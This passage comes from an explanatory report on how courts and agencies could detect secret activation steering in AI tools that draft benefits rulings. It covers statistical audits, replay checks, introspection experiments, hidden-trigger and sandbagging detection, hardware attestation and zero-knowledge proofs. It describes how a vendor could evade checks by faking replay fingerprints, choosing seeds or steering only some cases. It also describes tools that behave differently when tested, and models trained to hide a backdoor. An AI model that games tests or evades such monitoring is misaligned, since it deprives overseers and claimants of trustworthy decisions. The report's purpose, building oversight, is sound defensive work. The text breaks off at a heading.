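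These checks are designed to catch a vendor that swaps in a cheaper model. A steered tool could be running the exact model the vendor declared, so a matching fingerprint is weak evidence that nobody has steered it.

### What researchers have tried on steering

None of the experiments behind these five outside tests included activation steering. The table shows what each one did include.

| Test | What the auditor compares the tool with | Changes tried |
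|---|---|---|
| Two-sample text test | Trusted copy, or the tool's earlier answers | Compression, watermarking, retraining, swapped models |
| Rank-based test | Trusted copy | Compression, hidden instructions, retraining, swapped models |
| Log-probability tracking | The tool's earlier answers | Retraining, deleted weights, random noise in the weights |
| Border inputs | The tool's earlier answers | Retraining, deleted weights, random noise in the weights |
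| One-word fingerprint | Trusted source of the same model | Different models, different companies serving one model |

Watermarking and hidden instructions are the closest to steering, because both change the answers without changing the weights. The watermark in Gao and colleagues' experiment added 2.5 to the scores of a favoured set of tokens. That is larger than the 0.8 in the worked example of steered benefits appeals, and it applied throughout the text, whereas a vendor might care about only one decision in a long draft.

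The more sensitive tests would probably detect a vector added to every token of every request, since they can pick up very small changes to the weights, but no one has yet run the experiment. Detection seems much less likely for steering that applies only to certain cases.

Researchers have had some success training models to report when they are being steered. *Steering Awareness* describes retraining seven models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to detect a steering vector and name its concept. The best detection rate on concepts outside the training set was 95.5%, with no false alarms on unsteered controls. Detection worked less well for new kinds of vector that pointed in directions unlike those used in training.

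A court could not simply ask an ordinary tool this question, because the vendor would first have to install the specially trained model. The training also made models easier to steer, raising their susceptibility by 4 to 25 percentage points on one set of factual questions.

### Changing one fact at a time

The tests so far check for any change in a tool's answers. A claimant is more likely to ask whether the tool treats a particular kind of person or employer differently. In matched-case testing, the auditor gives the tool two versions of a case that differ in only one fact, such as the employer's name. If that fact is legally irrelevant, the outcome should be the same.

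The largest test of this kind on legal decisions shows how uneven an unsteered model can be. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) started from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and chose 65 factors that should not affect a sentence, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcasts the trial online. They rewrote the cases into versions that differed in one factor at a time. They left out cases where the law makes the factor relevant, as the defendant's occupation is in a bribery case. The resulting dataset, JudiFair, has 177,100 sets of case facts.

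The researchers asked 16 models to sentence the defendants. They tested 15 of the models at a temperature of zero. On average, changing a single factor changed the outcome in more than 15% of judgments (elsewhere the paper gives about 18%).

Some of those changes could be noise, so Hu and colleagues also tested whether they consistently went in one direction. About ten of the 96 comparisons for each model would look significant by chance at the 10% level. They therefore checked whether each model had more significant results than chance could explain, and 14 of the 15 did. The models generally gave women shorter sentences when sex made a difference, and tended to give people registered in rural areas longer sentences when household registration did. Earlier research had found the same patterns among human judges.

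The models whose sentences came closest to the real ones also tended to be more biased, perhaps because they had learned the courts' habits. None of the models was a good substitute for a judge, since their sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average.

This background bias makes steering harder to prove. Suppose a benefits tool grants 48% of appeals against one employer and 53% of otherwise identical appeals against another. The gap is a reason to stop using the tool, but it could have come from training. An auditor looking for tampering should run the same appeals through the declared model and compare the two gaps. If the declared model shows no gap, something else in the served system is producing the tool's gap.

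A matched-case test can also miss steering entirely. If a vector raises every claimant's chance of losing by the same amount, the gap between the two versions of each case stays the same. To detect this, the auditor has to compare the overall grant rate with the rate from a reference system or an earlier period.

It is also difficult to choose which fact to change. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a way to automate part of the search. A language model reads about 30 of a tool's inputs and suggests facts that might affect the answers. The software sets aside any fact that the model being tested openly gives as a reason, writes versions of the cases with and without each remaining fact, and tests 766 to 2,500 inputs for each. This could help an auditor who doesn't know which facts to test, but it would find steering tied to one employer only if the language model suggested that employer.

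### How many cases an auditor needs

Suppose the auditor compares two separate groups of similar cases, one decided before a suspected change and one after. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change. If the grant rates are p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a fall in the grant rate from 50% to 45%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 cases per group, which many agencies could manage.

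Steering is much harder to detect when it affects only a small share of cases. If it lowers the grant rate from 50% to 40% in only 5% of cases, the overall rate falls by half a point, to 49.5%. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a difference one-tenth as large takes about 100 times as many cases.

| What changes, and what the auditor knows | Cases needed per group |
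|---|---|
| Grants fall 5 points in all cases | About 1,560 |
| Grants fall 10 points in 5% of cases, and the auditor knows which | About 385 of the affected type |
| The same, but the auditor tests 20 equally common types separately | About 14,600 in total |
| The same, but the auditor looks only at the overall rate | About 157,000 |

The third row assumes that one of the auditor's 20 types happens to match the steered cases exactly. It also uses a stricter significance level for each type, because 20 tests would otherwise produce too many false alarms.

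An agency that decides 10,000 appeals a year would need almost 16 years to fill one group of 157,000. Meanwhile, steering would turn about 50 grants a year into denials. Over that time, changes in the law, the economy and the mix of claimants could easily move the grant rate by half a percentage point, so even a statistically significant result would be hard to interpret.

An auditor can use fewer cases by running each one through both the tool and a reference system, because differences between cases cancel out. Suppose the two systems disagree by chance on 15% of cases, equally in both directions, and steering turns another 5% from grants into denials. The auditor would then need about 630 cases to detect the steering. If steering caused only the half-point fall, the auditor would still need about 49,000. An auditor with limited money would therefore do better to start from a specific suspicion,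 such as a financial tie between the vendor and an employer, than to keep enlarging a general sample.

### When a tool can recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the tool handles test cases the same way as real ones. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of a product that behaved differently when tested. In 2015, US regulators announced that the cars' software detected official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University had already found much higher emissions by driving some of the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

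An AI tool might also behave differently when tested, either by design or because the test questions don't resemble its normal work. Repeated requests for a random number would stand out in a system that normally receives benefits appeals, and so would ten identical copies of one appeal. Passing an announced inspection therefore doesn't establish how the tool behaves on real cases.

Unannounced tests on live traffic examine the tool under the conditions of real use. An agency could take closed appeals, change the names and dates, and submit them through the same accounts and forms as real ones. For matched cases, it could send the two versions some days apart and vary which goes first, so that an ordinary update between them doesn't create a false pattern. Staff would have to make sure that no test appeal led to a real ruling or payment.

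The agency could also sample drafts the tool has already written for real claimants. The tool could not detect this test, because it would have written the drafts before anyone chose the sample. The rank-based test fits this approach, since it needs only one answer per case and Zhu and colleagues designed it to work with ordinary user questions. They did not try it against a company that knew exactly how the test worked. The agency would also need the full input behind each draft, including the hidden instructions and retrieved documents, to give the reference system the same material.

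## What can be learned by re-running a decision or inspecting the model's internals?

Outside tests can show that a tool's answers have changed, but not what changed them. An investigator who has a trusted copy of the declared model can learn more from a replay check, which re-runs a recorded case on that copy and compares the result with the original. A replay check also suits a legal dispute because it starts from the decision the claimant is contesting.

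### Replaying one decision

Suppose a benefits tool has drafted a denial and the claimant suspects steering. To re-run the decision, the investigator needs the exact text the model received, every token of the draft, the sampling settings and the random seed, which are available only if the vendor kept them. The seed is the number from which software generates its random draws, so anyone who has it can repeat them.

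Having the reference system write the draft again may not reproduce it, because one different token can change everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which a Qwen model answered the same question 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and produced 80 different outputs.

Karvonen and colleagues instead feed the recorded input and the recorded draft through the reference model together. At each position, the model scores the possible next tokens given the text recorded so far. The software then works out which token the reference system would have drawn. Most current serving software draws a token by adding a random number g, scaled by the temperature T, to each token's score z, and choosing the highest total:

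total(w) = z(w) + T × g(w)

The seed fixes every g, so the draw is repeatable. For each token, the researchers' method, Token-DiFR, takes the highest total on the reference system and subtracts that system's total for the token the tool wrote. The gap is zero if the two tokens match.

In the earlier example, the model gave "eligible" a score of 2.0 and "ineligible" a score of 1.5. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed gives random numbers of 0.3 and 0.5. The totals are 2.3 and 2.0, so the reference system chooses "eligible". A tool that secretly adds 1.0 to "ineligible" gets totals of 2.3 and 3.0, so it writes "ineligible". The investigator sees that the tool's output doesn't match the reference system's choice, and that the two reference totals differ by 0.3.

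A match at the decisive word is weak evidence that the tool is not steered. Suppose steering cuts the chance of "grant" from 60% to 40% in close cases. With the same seed, the steered tool and the reference system will choose different words in the 20% of those cases where steering changed the word, and they will agree in the other 80%.

The investigator also has to compare the whole draft, because the reference model bases its predictions on the recorded text. If two pages of that text already cast doubt on the claimant, the reference model will probably predict a denial too. The mismatches would then be in the earlier reasoning, where the steering first changed the wording.

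### Why honest machines disagree

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of a sum can change the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000 because each 4 is rounded away, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. Different graphics processors add numbers in different orders, and the order can also depend on how many other users' requests a server is handling. The resulting rounding differences slightly change the model's scores and occasionally the chosen token. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens still matched.

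To set a threshold, the investigator runs the declared model on several kinds of trusted hardware and records the average gap for many batches of tokens. The threshold might be the level that only 1% of these trusted batches exceed. Rounding alone is unlikely to explain a disputed batch above that level.

The two sides in a lawsuit could disagree about which setups count as honest. For one Qwen model, using different but legitimate serving software produced an average gap of 0.06, while compressing the model's weights to 4 bits, which the test was supposed to catch, produced a gap of 0.05. Karvonen and colleagues left the alternative software out of their main honest group. A vendor's expert could argue for including it, which would make real changes harder to detect.

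A gap above the threshold doesn't prove tampering either. The researchers checked five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B and found such gaps at three. Two of the three used an older prompt format with older standing instructions, which probably explained much of the difference.

### How much text a replay needs

Karvonen and colleagues report accuracy as AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen altered batch gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

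Token-DiFR detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 using 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. At false alarm rates below 1%, the AUC was 0.977. Smaller changes took much more text to detect. For a milder compression of the model's working memory, the AUC was 0.92 at 300 tokens and 0.998 at 3,000. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was hard to detect in the Qwen model even with 10,000 tokens, unless the investigator used the same hardware and software as the vendor.

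Karvonen and colleagues did not test steering, so nobody knows how many tokens a replay would need to detect steering weak enough to leave the prose normal. Their simulated software fault is a useful comparison because it also affected few tokens. In 1% of draws, the software picked one of the top two tokens at random, regardless of their scores. For the Qwen model, averaging the gaps did not detect the fault. A score based only on the largest gaps detected it perfectly, but needed 10,000 tokens.

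Few rulings are that long, so the investigator might have to combine several drafts. The result would then be evidence that the tool was altered, but it wouldn't show that the alteration changed this claimant's draft.

A single word can still be informative if the investigator chooses it before running the test. When the small Llama model ran unmodified, only about one token in 1,000 had a gap above roughly 0.12. The 0.3 gap in the example would therefore be unusual at a word chosen in advance, though a 2,000-token draft from an unmodified model would contain about two gaps above 0.12. Even without modification, mismatches are more common where two tokens are nearly tied, as they are in a close case. To allow for this, the investigator could replay the decisive word on several machines running the unmodified model and see how much its score varies.

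### Comparing activations

Comparing tokens can miss small changes inside the model, because these often leave the chosen token the same. The researchers' second method, Activation-DiFR, compares activations instead. Storing thousands of numbers for every token would take too much space, so the vendor's software multiplies each list of activations by an agreed random matrix to reduce it to a few numbers, and stores those as a fingerprint. Fingerprints roughly preserve the distances between lists of activations, so two very different lists should have different fingerprints. During the replay, the reference system calculates its own fingerprints, and the investigator measures how far they are from the vendor's.

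Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, and the milder compression almost perfectly from 16. It works without the seed, but the vendor must save the fingerprints when the tool makes the original decision.

The researchers did not try this method on steering either, but the formula for steering suggests that it should work well. If the tool adds αv at layer 40, the activations before that point should match the reference system's apart from rounding. Just after it, they should differ by

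h′ − h = αv

If the vendor saved the full activations, the investigator could find the first layer where they differ from the re-run, which no outside test can do. Averaging the difference over many tokens would cancel much of the rounding error and leave the steering vector. The investigator could then measure the vector's effect on rulings, but would still need a hash of the weights file to tell whether it came from steering code or an edited bias term.

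Fingerprints taken only from layers before the steering would not reveal it, because they would match even if every later layer had worked from altered numbers.

### Checking a sample of the calculation

Replay checks require the investigator to run the whole model. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes less computation. When the tool answers, the vendor's software calculates a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from the activations and sends it with the answer. The vendor can't change any of the activations later without failing a check against the code. The investigator then picks some layers, the vendor has to reveal activations from them, and the investigator recalculates those activations from the published weights.

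On a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the method added 0.97% to the computing time for each answer. Checking took about 12 milliseconds and didn't require a graphics processor. The method detected 96.02% of attacks, compared with 82.59% for TOPLOC, an earlier fingerprinting method.

Of the three methods, this one was tested on the attacks most similar to steering. Some of those attacks added random noise to the model's weights, and Baser and colleagues note that an attacker could do the same to the activations. But *Inside the Unfair Judge* found that random vectors moved scores far less than steering vectors of the same size. Steering can therefore have the same effect with a smaller change, so the 96% figure may overstate how often this method would catch it.

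The method can miss a change in a layer that nobody checks, or one so small that it falls within the allowance for rounding. Checking more cases makes the first kind of miss less likely. Suppose a vendor steers one layer, and each check has a 25% chance of covering that layer. If the change is large enough to detect, the chance of missing it in 20 independent checks is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. More checks won't help if the change is within the rounding allowance every time.

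### Could a vendor fake a match?

Matching fingerprints show that the declared model could have processed the recorded text, but not that it wrote it. A dishonest vendor could use the steered model to write a denial, feed that denial through the unsteered model, and save the fingerprints from the second run. The replay would then match. Karvonen and colleagues call such a match a proof of "reconstructability" rather than of authentic generation. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that their commitment checks don't establish an answer's origin either.

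Karvonen and colleagues point out that faking fingerprints removes the usual motive for cheating, because a company that compresses its model to save money would have to run the full model as well and would lose the saving. But a vendor who steers a benefits tool wants different rulings and may be willing to pay for a second run.

They answer the objection by using the seed. A known seed almost fully determines the declared model's output, so a steered draft should contain tokens that the reference system would not have sampled. Adding fingerprints allows a closer check of the calculation.

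Re-running a decision works as a check only if the vendor doesn't choose the seed. Suppose the unmodified model has a 40% chance of denying a claim. The vendor could run it with one seed after another until it produces a denial, which would take 2.5 attempts on average, and then report that seed. A re-run with that seed would match every token, even though the vendor had picked the outcome. The agency could prevent this by setting the seed itself before the tool receives the case.

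A simpler solution is to require temperature zero for every real decision, so that replaying it needs no seed. If the agency used temperature zero only for spot checks, a vendor could run the unaltered model for those requests and the altered one for everything else.

### Asking the model

A judge who asks the tool whether someone is steering it probably won't get a reliable answer unless the model has had special training. *Steering Awareness*, by Fonseca Rivera and Africa, reports a 95.5% detection rate with such training, but without it the same models reported steering in at most 8.1% of steered trials.

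Even a trained model could miss almost all vectors in unfamiliar directions. Fonseca Rivera and Africa built some using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which activations vary most. Google's Gemma 2 9B detected these in about 1% of trials, though they were the same size as familiar ones. Someone who knew how the detector worked could choose such a vector to avoid detection.

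Weak steering also escaped detection. Gemma reported 94% of injections at a strength of 2, 56% at 1 and none at 0.5. A vendor trying to tip only close cases would prefer a low strength.

The training had serious side effects. Gemma's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. The Qwen models lost less, but the share of harmful requests that one of them complied with rose from 1% to 23%, even without steering. The training also makes models easier to steer, so an agency that installed a model trained this way as a safeguard could end up with a less accurate and more vulnerable tool.

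Researchers have also looked for this ability in models without special training. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic injected vectors for 50 randomly chosen words into Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the models sometimes reported the injection and named the word. Fonseca Rivera and Africa describe the models' reliability as low.

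Later work found similar abilities in models with public weights. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), models detected injected vectors at "moderate rates" with no false alarms. The ability was absent before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Training on preferences between answers could produce it, but ordinary training on example answers did not. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) extends the test to 821 concepts and two much larger models, one Qwen and one Llama. It found that detecting an injection doesn't depend on knowing what was injected. Stronger injections made the models' answers less coherent.

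A model's internals may contain more information than its answer. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes steering a Qwen model by injecting concepts while it processed earlier text, then switching the steering off before it answered. Fonseca Rivera and Africa summarise the result as showing that the model contains a detection signal, which its final layers suppress. An investigator who can read the middle layers might therefore detect steering that the model denies.

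A "yes" from the tool would be a good reason to investigate, since false alarms were rare in these experiments. A "no" would be very weak evidence that the tool is unmodified, because most of the injected vectors stood for simple concepts, and a vendor's vector might encode something harder to detect, such as a slight reluctance to believe claimants. The vendor also controls the tool's instructions and filters, and could use them to make it answer "no" every time.

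### Looking for hidden behaviour in the model

Sometimes the change is in the weights file. If the vendor claims to use an unmodified public model, comparing hashes will show whether its file matches the public one. But many vendors have good reasons to retrain or compress a model, which also changes the hash, so the investigator still needs to find out whether the file contains improper changes.

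*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to look for behaviour that appears only in narrow circumstances. The researchers train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the hidden trigger, so the clean model learns only the suspect model's normal behaviour. The researchers then run both models on a wider set of prompts and look for those where the two models' activations differ most.

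One of their test models produced a quote from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter did not trigger the quote but still scored about six standard deviations above normal. An investigator could therefore get close to the trigger without knowing it in advance. The method also exposed a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests, but it gave only a weak signal for political censorship in two Chinese models.

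When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to evade detection, the hidden behaviour became unreliable. Their most successful attempt cut the score to 0.91 standard deviations, but the model then responded to only 13% of the triggers. They tried this with just one hidden behaviour.

A benefits tool that favours one employer would have a narrow trigger of this kind. An agency could run its past appeals through both models and check whether the appeals on which they differ most involve the same employer. The set would have to include that employer's appeals, because a trigger such as an account number has no related topics that could reveal it. If the vendor let the investigator record activations while the serving code was running, the method might also find steering that applies only to certain appeals, though nobody has tried this. It would probably miss steering that applies to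 every appeal, because the clean model would learn to copy it.

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a faster scan for models that have lost their safety training. The scan feeds the model pairs of requests, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse, and measures how clearly the activations separate the harmful requests from the harmless ones. A second check compares the direction of that separation with that of a clean copy of the model. The scan takes less than a minute.

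In cross-validation, the first check classified 10 of 14 models correctly. One of the four it misclassified had been altered to comply with almost every harmful request, but its activations looked normal, and the second check missed it too. Messenger excludes attacks that leave the weights unchanged, so the scan isn't designed to find steering. To look for bias against claimants, someone would have to write new pairs of legal texts and test whether the scan works on them.

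### What the vendor has to provide

These methods require much more cooperation from the vendor than an outside test does.

| Method | What the investigator needs | Changes researchers tried |
|---|---|---|
| Token replay | Weights, full input and output, settings, and the seed unless the temperature is zero | Compression, wrong seeds, wrong temperature, sampling faults |
| Activation replay | Weights, full input and output, and fingerprints saved during the original run | Mainly compression |
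| Commitments | Published weights, a code sent with each answer, and proofs on request | Random noise, altered prompts, compression, skipped layers |
| Asking the model | Permission to ask the tool about itself, and a specially trained model for higher detection rates | Steering with concept vectors |
| Matched clean model | Access to the suspect model's activations, and a clean public model | Hidden triggers, deliberate underperformance, cheating on coding tasks, censorship |
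| Safety scan | Access to the model's activations, and a clean copy for the second check | Weakened or missing safety training |

If the weights are private, an independent expert can run a replay only on the vendor's machines or with a copy obtained under a confidentiality order. Either way, the expert would have to verify that the reference model is the one the vendor originally declared. Otherwise, the vendor could supply a model with the steering vector already built into a bias term, and the steered tool would pass every replay.

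## Can a vendor prove which model and settings produced a decision?

An agency can have the vendor publish a hash of the model when the agency adopts the tool, to stop the vendor from supplying an already steered reference model for a replay check. The vendor can then attach signed evidence to every draft, showing what ran on the machine. Both steps have to happen before anyone disputes a decision.

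### Fixing the model in advance

SHA-3-256, a widely used hash standard, reduces a file of any size to a 256-bit hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If a vendor publishes the hash of its weights in January and hands a model to a court in October, an expert can hash the October file and compare the two hashes to see whether it is the same model.

A plain hash doesn't hide content that people can guess. If an agency published the hash of a one-word outcome, anyone could hash "grant" and "deny" and see which one matched. A cryptographic commitment avoids this by joining the content x to a long random number r before hashing:

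c = H(r ‖ x)

The agency publishes c and keeps r and x secret. It can later show both to a judge, who recomputes c. The agency cannot find a different x that produces the same c, so publishing c commits it to a confidential draft without revealing the draft's contents.

### What a hash of the weights misses

A hash of the weights won't reveal steering applied by the serving code, because the steering vector is not in the weights file. Hashing the code as well would expose code written to steer. But if the approved software has an option to load a vector from a separate file, the vendor can steer by replacing that file without changing either hash.

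Camargo proposes a signed record that covers more of the served system:

R = Sign(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

Here θ is the weights, I the rules that alter activations or probabilities, S the sampling settings, C the serving code and t the time. He also describes a deployment manifest, a list of hashes that adds the hidden instructions and the retrieval system to these items but leaves out the serving code and the time. An adjudication tool needs a record of everything on both lists.

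| Part | What the vendor should hash | What someone could do if the record omitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every weights file, including add-ons | Swap the model or edit a bias term |
| Instructions | The complete standing text | Tell the model to resolve doubts for the employer |
| Retrieval | The document collection, search software and settings | Hide rulings that claimants won |
| Activation edits | Vectors, layers, strengths and the conditions that trigger them | Steer all appeals, or only some |
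| Probability edits | The scoring rules | Favour "ineligible" just before the draw |
| Sampling | Temperature, drawing method and source of the seed | Try seeds until the model denies the claim |
| Filters | The rules for blocking or rewriting text | Change the finished draft |
| Serving code | All software on the machine, from start-up onward | Add any of these changes in code |
| Time | A timestamp from an outside body | Pass off a later setup as the original |

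If the tool uses no activation edits, the vendor should sign a statement saying so. An investigator who later found a steering vector could then show that the vendor had signed a false statement. If the vendor had only left the field blank, it could argue that it never denied using one. The vendor can keep its instructions and rules secret from the public, since an authorised auditor can check them against the hashes.

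### From start-up to a signed answer

A vendor could publish hashes of one set of files and run another. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware meant to address this problem. It is a protected area of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that neither the operating system nor the company hosting the machine can see or change what happens inside. Intel and AMD build TEEs into server processors, and Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the graphics processor, where most AI calculations run.

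When a TEE starts, the processor hashes the software and data loaded into it. This hash is called the measurement. In remote attestation, the processor signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer, and someone elsewhere checks the signature.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, works out a full design for a public agency that uses a language model to score grant applications. As in Nevada's unemployment appeals, the agency decides individual applications, and people make the final decision. The design works as follows:

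1. The agency's software hashes the application as filed. It then strips out hidden content, such as white text and metadata, and hashes the cleaned version. It records anything that looks like an instruction to the model, so an auditor can see what it removed.
2. The TEE starts, and the processor measures the software that runs the model, the weights, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the "security-critical configuration".
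3. An outside verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. The processor signs the measurement M together with the nonce and the time: A = Sign(M ‖ nonce ‖ timestamp). Because the nonce is new, nobody can reuse an old report from an honest machine.
4. The verifier compares M with a reference manifest, which lists the approved hashes. The agency signed and published this manifest when it adopted its policy, so it can't quietly change the definition of "approved" afterwards.
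5. Inside the TEE, the software confirms that it received the cleaned application, assembles the full prompt, runs the model, and hashes both the prompt and the answer.
6. The software signs the answer, all the hashes, the attestation and an outside timestamp, using a key it created inside the TEE. This signed bundle then goes into a tamper-evident log.

The bundle is a provenance certificate, a signed record of how an answer was produced. If the vendor added steering code or a vector to the measured files after approval, M would change and the comparison in step 4 would fail. If an employee rewrote the answer after it left the TEE, the signature would no longer match.

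A benefits agency would have to extend the design. The measured items don't expressly include steering vectors, probability edits or sampling settings, so the "security-critical configuration" would have to cover them. The design also lacks a retrieval step, which a tool that drafts rulings needs to look up statutes and earlier decisions. Grant agencies have a reason to hide the rubric, because applicants could tailor proposals to the model, but that reason is weaker for a tool that applies public law.

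A more serious problem is that attestation only detects departures from the approved manifest, so if the approved software already contained a steering vector, every later check would pass. Bicakci notes that an agency that maintains its own manifest has a conflict of interest, and would prefer an independent body to hold it. That body would also have to inspect the software behind the hashes. Otherwise it could confirm only that the vendor was running the same software each time, even if that software steered the model.

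### What attestation costs

Bicakci's paper gives no measured overhead, but two other teams built working systems. One, described in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), is designed to link a live model to an audit it has passed. An auditor loads test questions into a TEE and the vendor loads its encrypted weights, so neither sees the other's material. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed result. Later, when a user sends a prompt, another TEE returns the answer with an attestation that ties together the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the test result.

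An agency could use this to test the tool on matched appeals without showing them to the vendor in advance. But a tool that steered only certain appeals could still pass the test, and every later draft would then carry a valid certificate.

Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which could not use a graphics processor. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The same model on a CPU without the enclave cost $2.61, so using a CPU raised the cost about 22-fold and the enclave slightly more than doubled it. At these rates, a 2,000-token draft would take 18 minutes and cost about 12 cents. Many agencies could accept that, although reading a long hearing record would add to both the time and the cost.

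Newer hardware removes most of the slowdown. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a test environment in which regulators can check what AI agents do before release. It records every action an agent takes or attempts, and signs the whole record. The recording, checks and signatures added less than 1% to the running time of models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on an H100 GPU attached to an Intel processor with a trusted execution environment (TEE). In earlier benchmarks, the overhead of running a model inside such hardware was under 7%.

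KNOX limits delay by requesting a single hardware attestation per record, which takes about 4 milliseconds. The attestation authenticates a key inside the TEE, and the software uses that key to sign individual records in about 0.1 milliseconds each. A benefits tool could sign every draft the same way.

### Proof without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. It relies on mathematics, so the court does not have to trust the chip's manufacturer, as it does with attestation.

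Cryptographers invented zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s. Joshua Kroll and others brought them into legal scholarship in "Accountable Algorithms" (2017), a law review article about government decisions made by software. They argued that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. An agency could instead commit to its decision rules in advance, then prove for each person that it had applied those rules to that person's data. They called this procedural regularity, and one of their examples was the US visa lottery.

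For a language model, the vendor publishes a commitment C to its weights w. When the model turns an input x into an answer y, the vendor supplies a proof of this statement:

there are weights w such that commit(w) = C and f(w, x) = y

The function f is the model's declared calculation. A steered tool calculates something else, so the vendor should be unable to prove that the declared calculation produced a steered answer, unless the vendor built the steering vector into w before publishing C. With a public model, an expert can expose this by computing the commitment from the original weights and comparing it with C. With a private model, the proof shows only that the vendor used the same weights each time. The proof also takes x as given, so it can't show whether the search component left out a helpful ruling.

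Until recently, such proofs required too much computation to be practical for large models. *Accountable Algorithms* dealt with ordinary programs, whereas a language model does billions of calculations for every token. *Sable* (2026) compares proof systems and gives figures equivalent to about 0.4 seconds per token for zkLLM, an earlier system, on a 13-billion-parameter model. Sable itself takes about 15 to 24 milliseconds per token on a 32-billion-parameter model. Some of the improvement comes from a faster graphics processor. Sable also does not yet hide the model's weights.

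In November 2026, Anthropic and its academic partners released FlashProve, a prototype that does hide them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to check that an answer came from the model a developer claims to serve. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. One H100 with 24 processor cores handled about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was 18.78 MB and took about 17 seconds to check. The prototype used about 72 times as much computing per graphics processor as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load.

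Those multiples would be prohibitive for a public chatbot, but an agency has far fewer requests. If it decides 10,000 appeals a year and each involves 20,000 tokens, one H100 proving 110 tokens a second could generate the year's proofs in about three weeks. The actual time would be longer, because the tests used only 1,024 tokens of context and one part of the calculation grows faster than the length of the text.

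FlashProve's checking software also needs scrutiny before a court relies on it. The team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol and a slow reference version of the checker. Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The program that creates the proofs hasn't been verified this way. An error there shouldn't make a sound checker accept a false proof, but it could leak the vendor's secrets.

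A faster option is to prove only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove one run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The paper's lighter protocol commits to the whole run in about 6 milliseconds, and the checker then examines one path of activations through the network in about 12 milliseconds. Like the sampled checks in *TensorCommitments*, this protocol could miss a change outside the path it examines.

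### What to record for each decision

A certificate lets a court check hashes, but a replay check also needs the material behind them. For each draft, the log entry should contain:

- the case number, a sequence number and the time;
- the case file as the party filed it and as the model received it;
- the full prompt, with the retrieved documents in order;
- the hash of the approved manifest and the attestation;
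- the temperature, the seed, the type of processor and the number of requests it was handling together, since that number can affect rounding;
- every token the model wrote, before and after filtering;
- the referee's decision, and any disagreement with the draft.

A vendor that uses activation fingerprints should save them here too. The referee's decision should go in a separate field because the certificate covers only what the tool wrote.

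To stop anyone from rewriting an entry later, the software can chain the entries together. Duddu and colleagues use this formula:

c(i) = H(c(i−1) ‖ i ‖ m(i))

Here m(i) is the hash of entry i, and c(i) is the chain value after adding it. Suppose the log has 500 entries and someone changes a word in entry 200. That changes m(200), which changes c(200) and every later value up to c(500). Deleting or reordering entries also changes the final value. Anyone with a trustworthy copy of the original c(500) can detect the edit by recalculating the chain.

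The copy has to be outside the vendor's control. Otherwise the vendor could edit entry 200, recalculate the 300 values after it, and present a chain that looks consistent. KNOX prevents this by having the hardware sign the final value. An agency could also send the latest value to the court or an archive every evening, which would cost almost nothing.

Chaining can't reveal a decision that nobody logged. The agency should reject any draft that arrives without a log entry, and regularly compare the entries with its own list of cases. The sequence numbers would also show whether a referee had asked for five drafts and kept the one he liked.

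Checking one entry in a long chain is awkward for a claimant because she has to recalculate the chain using everyone else's entries. Bicakci recommends a log built as a Merkle tree, in which software hashes entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. In a log with a million entries, a claimant could confirm that hers is present using about 20 hashes and none of the other claimants' files.

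### How a court would check a certificate

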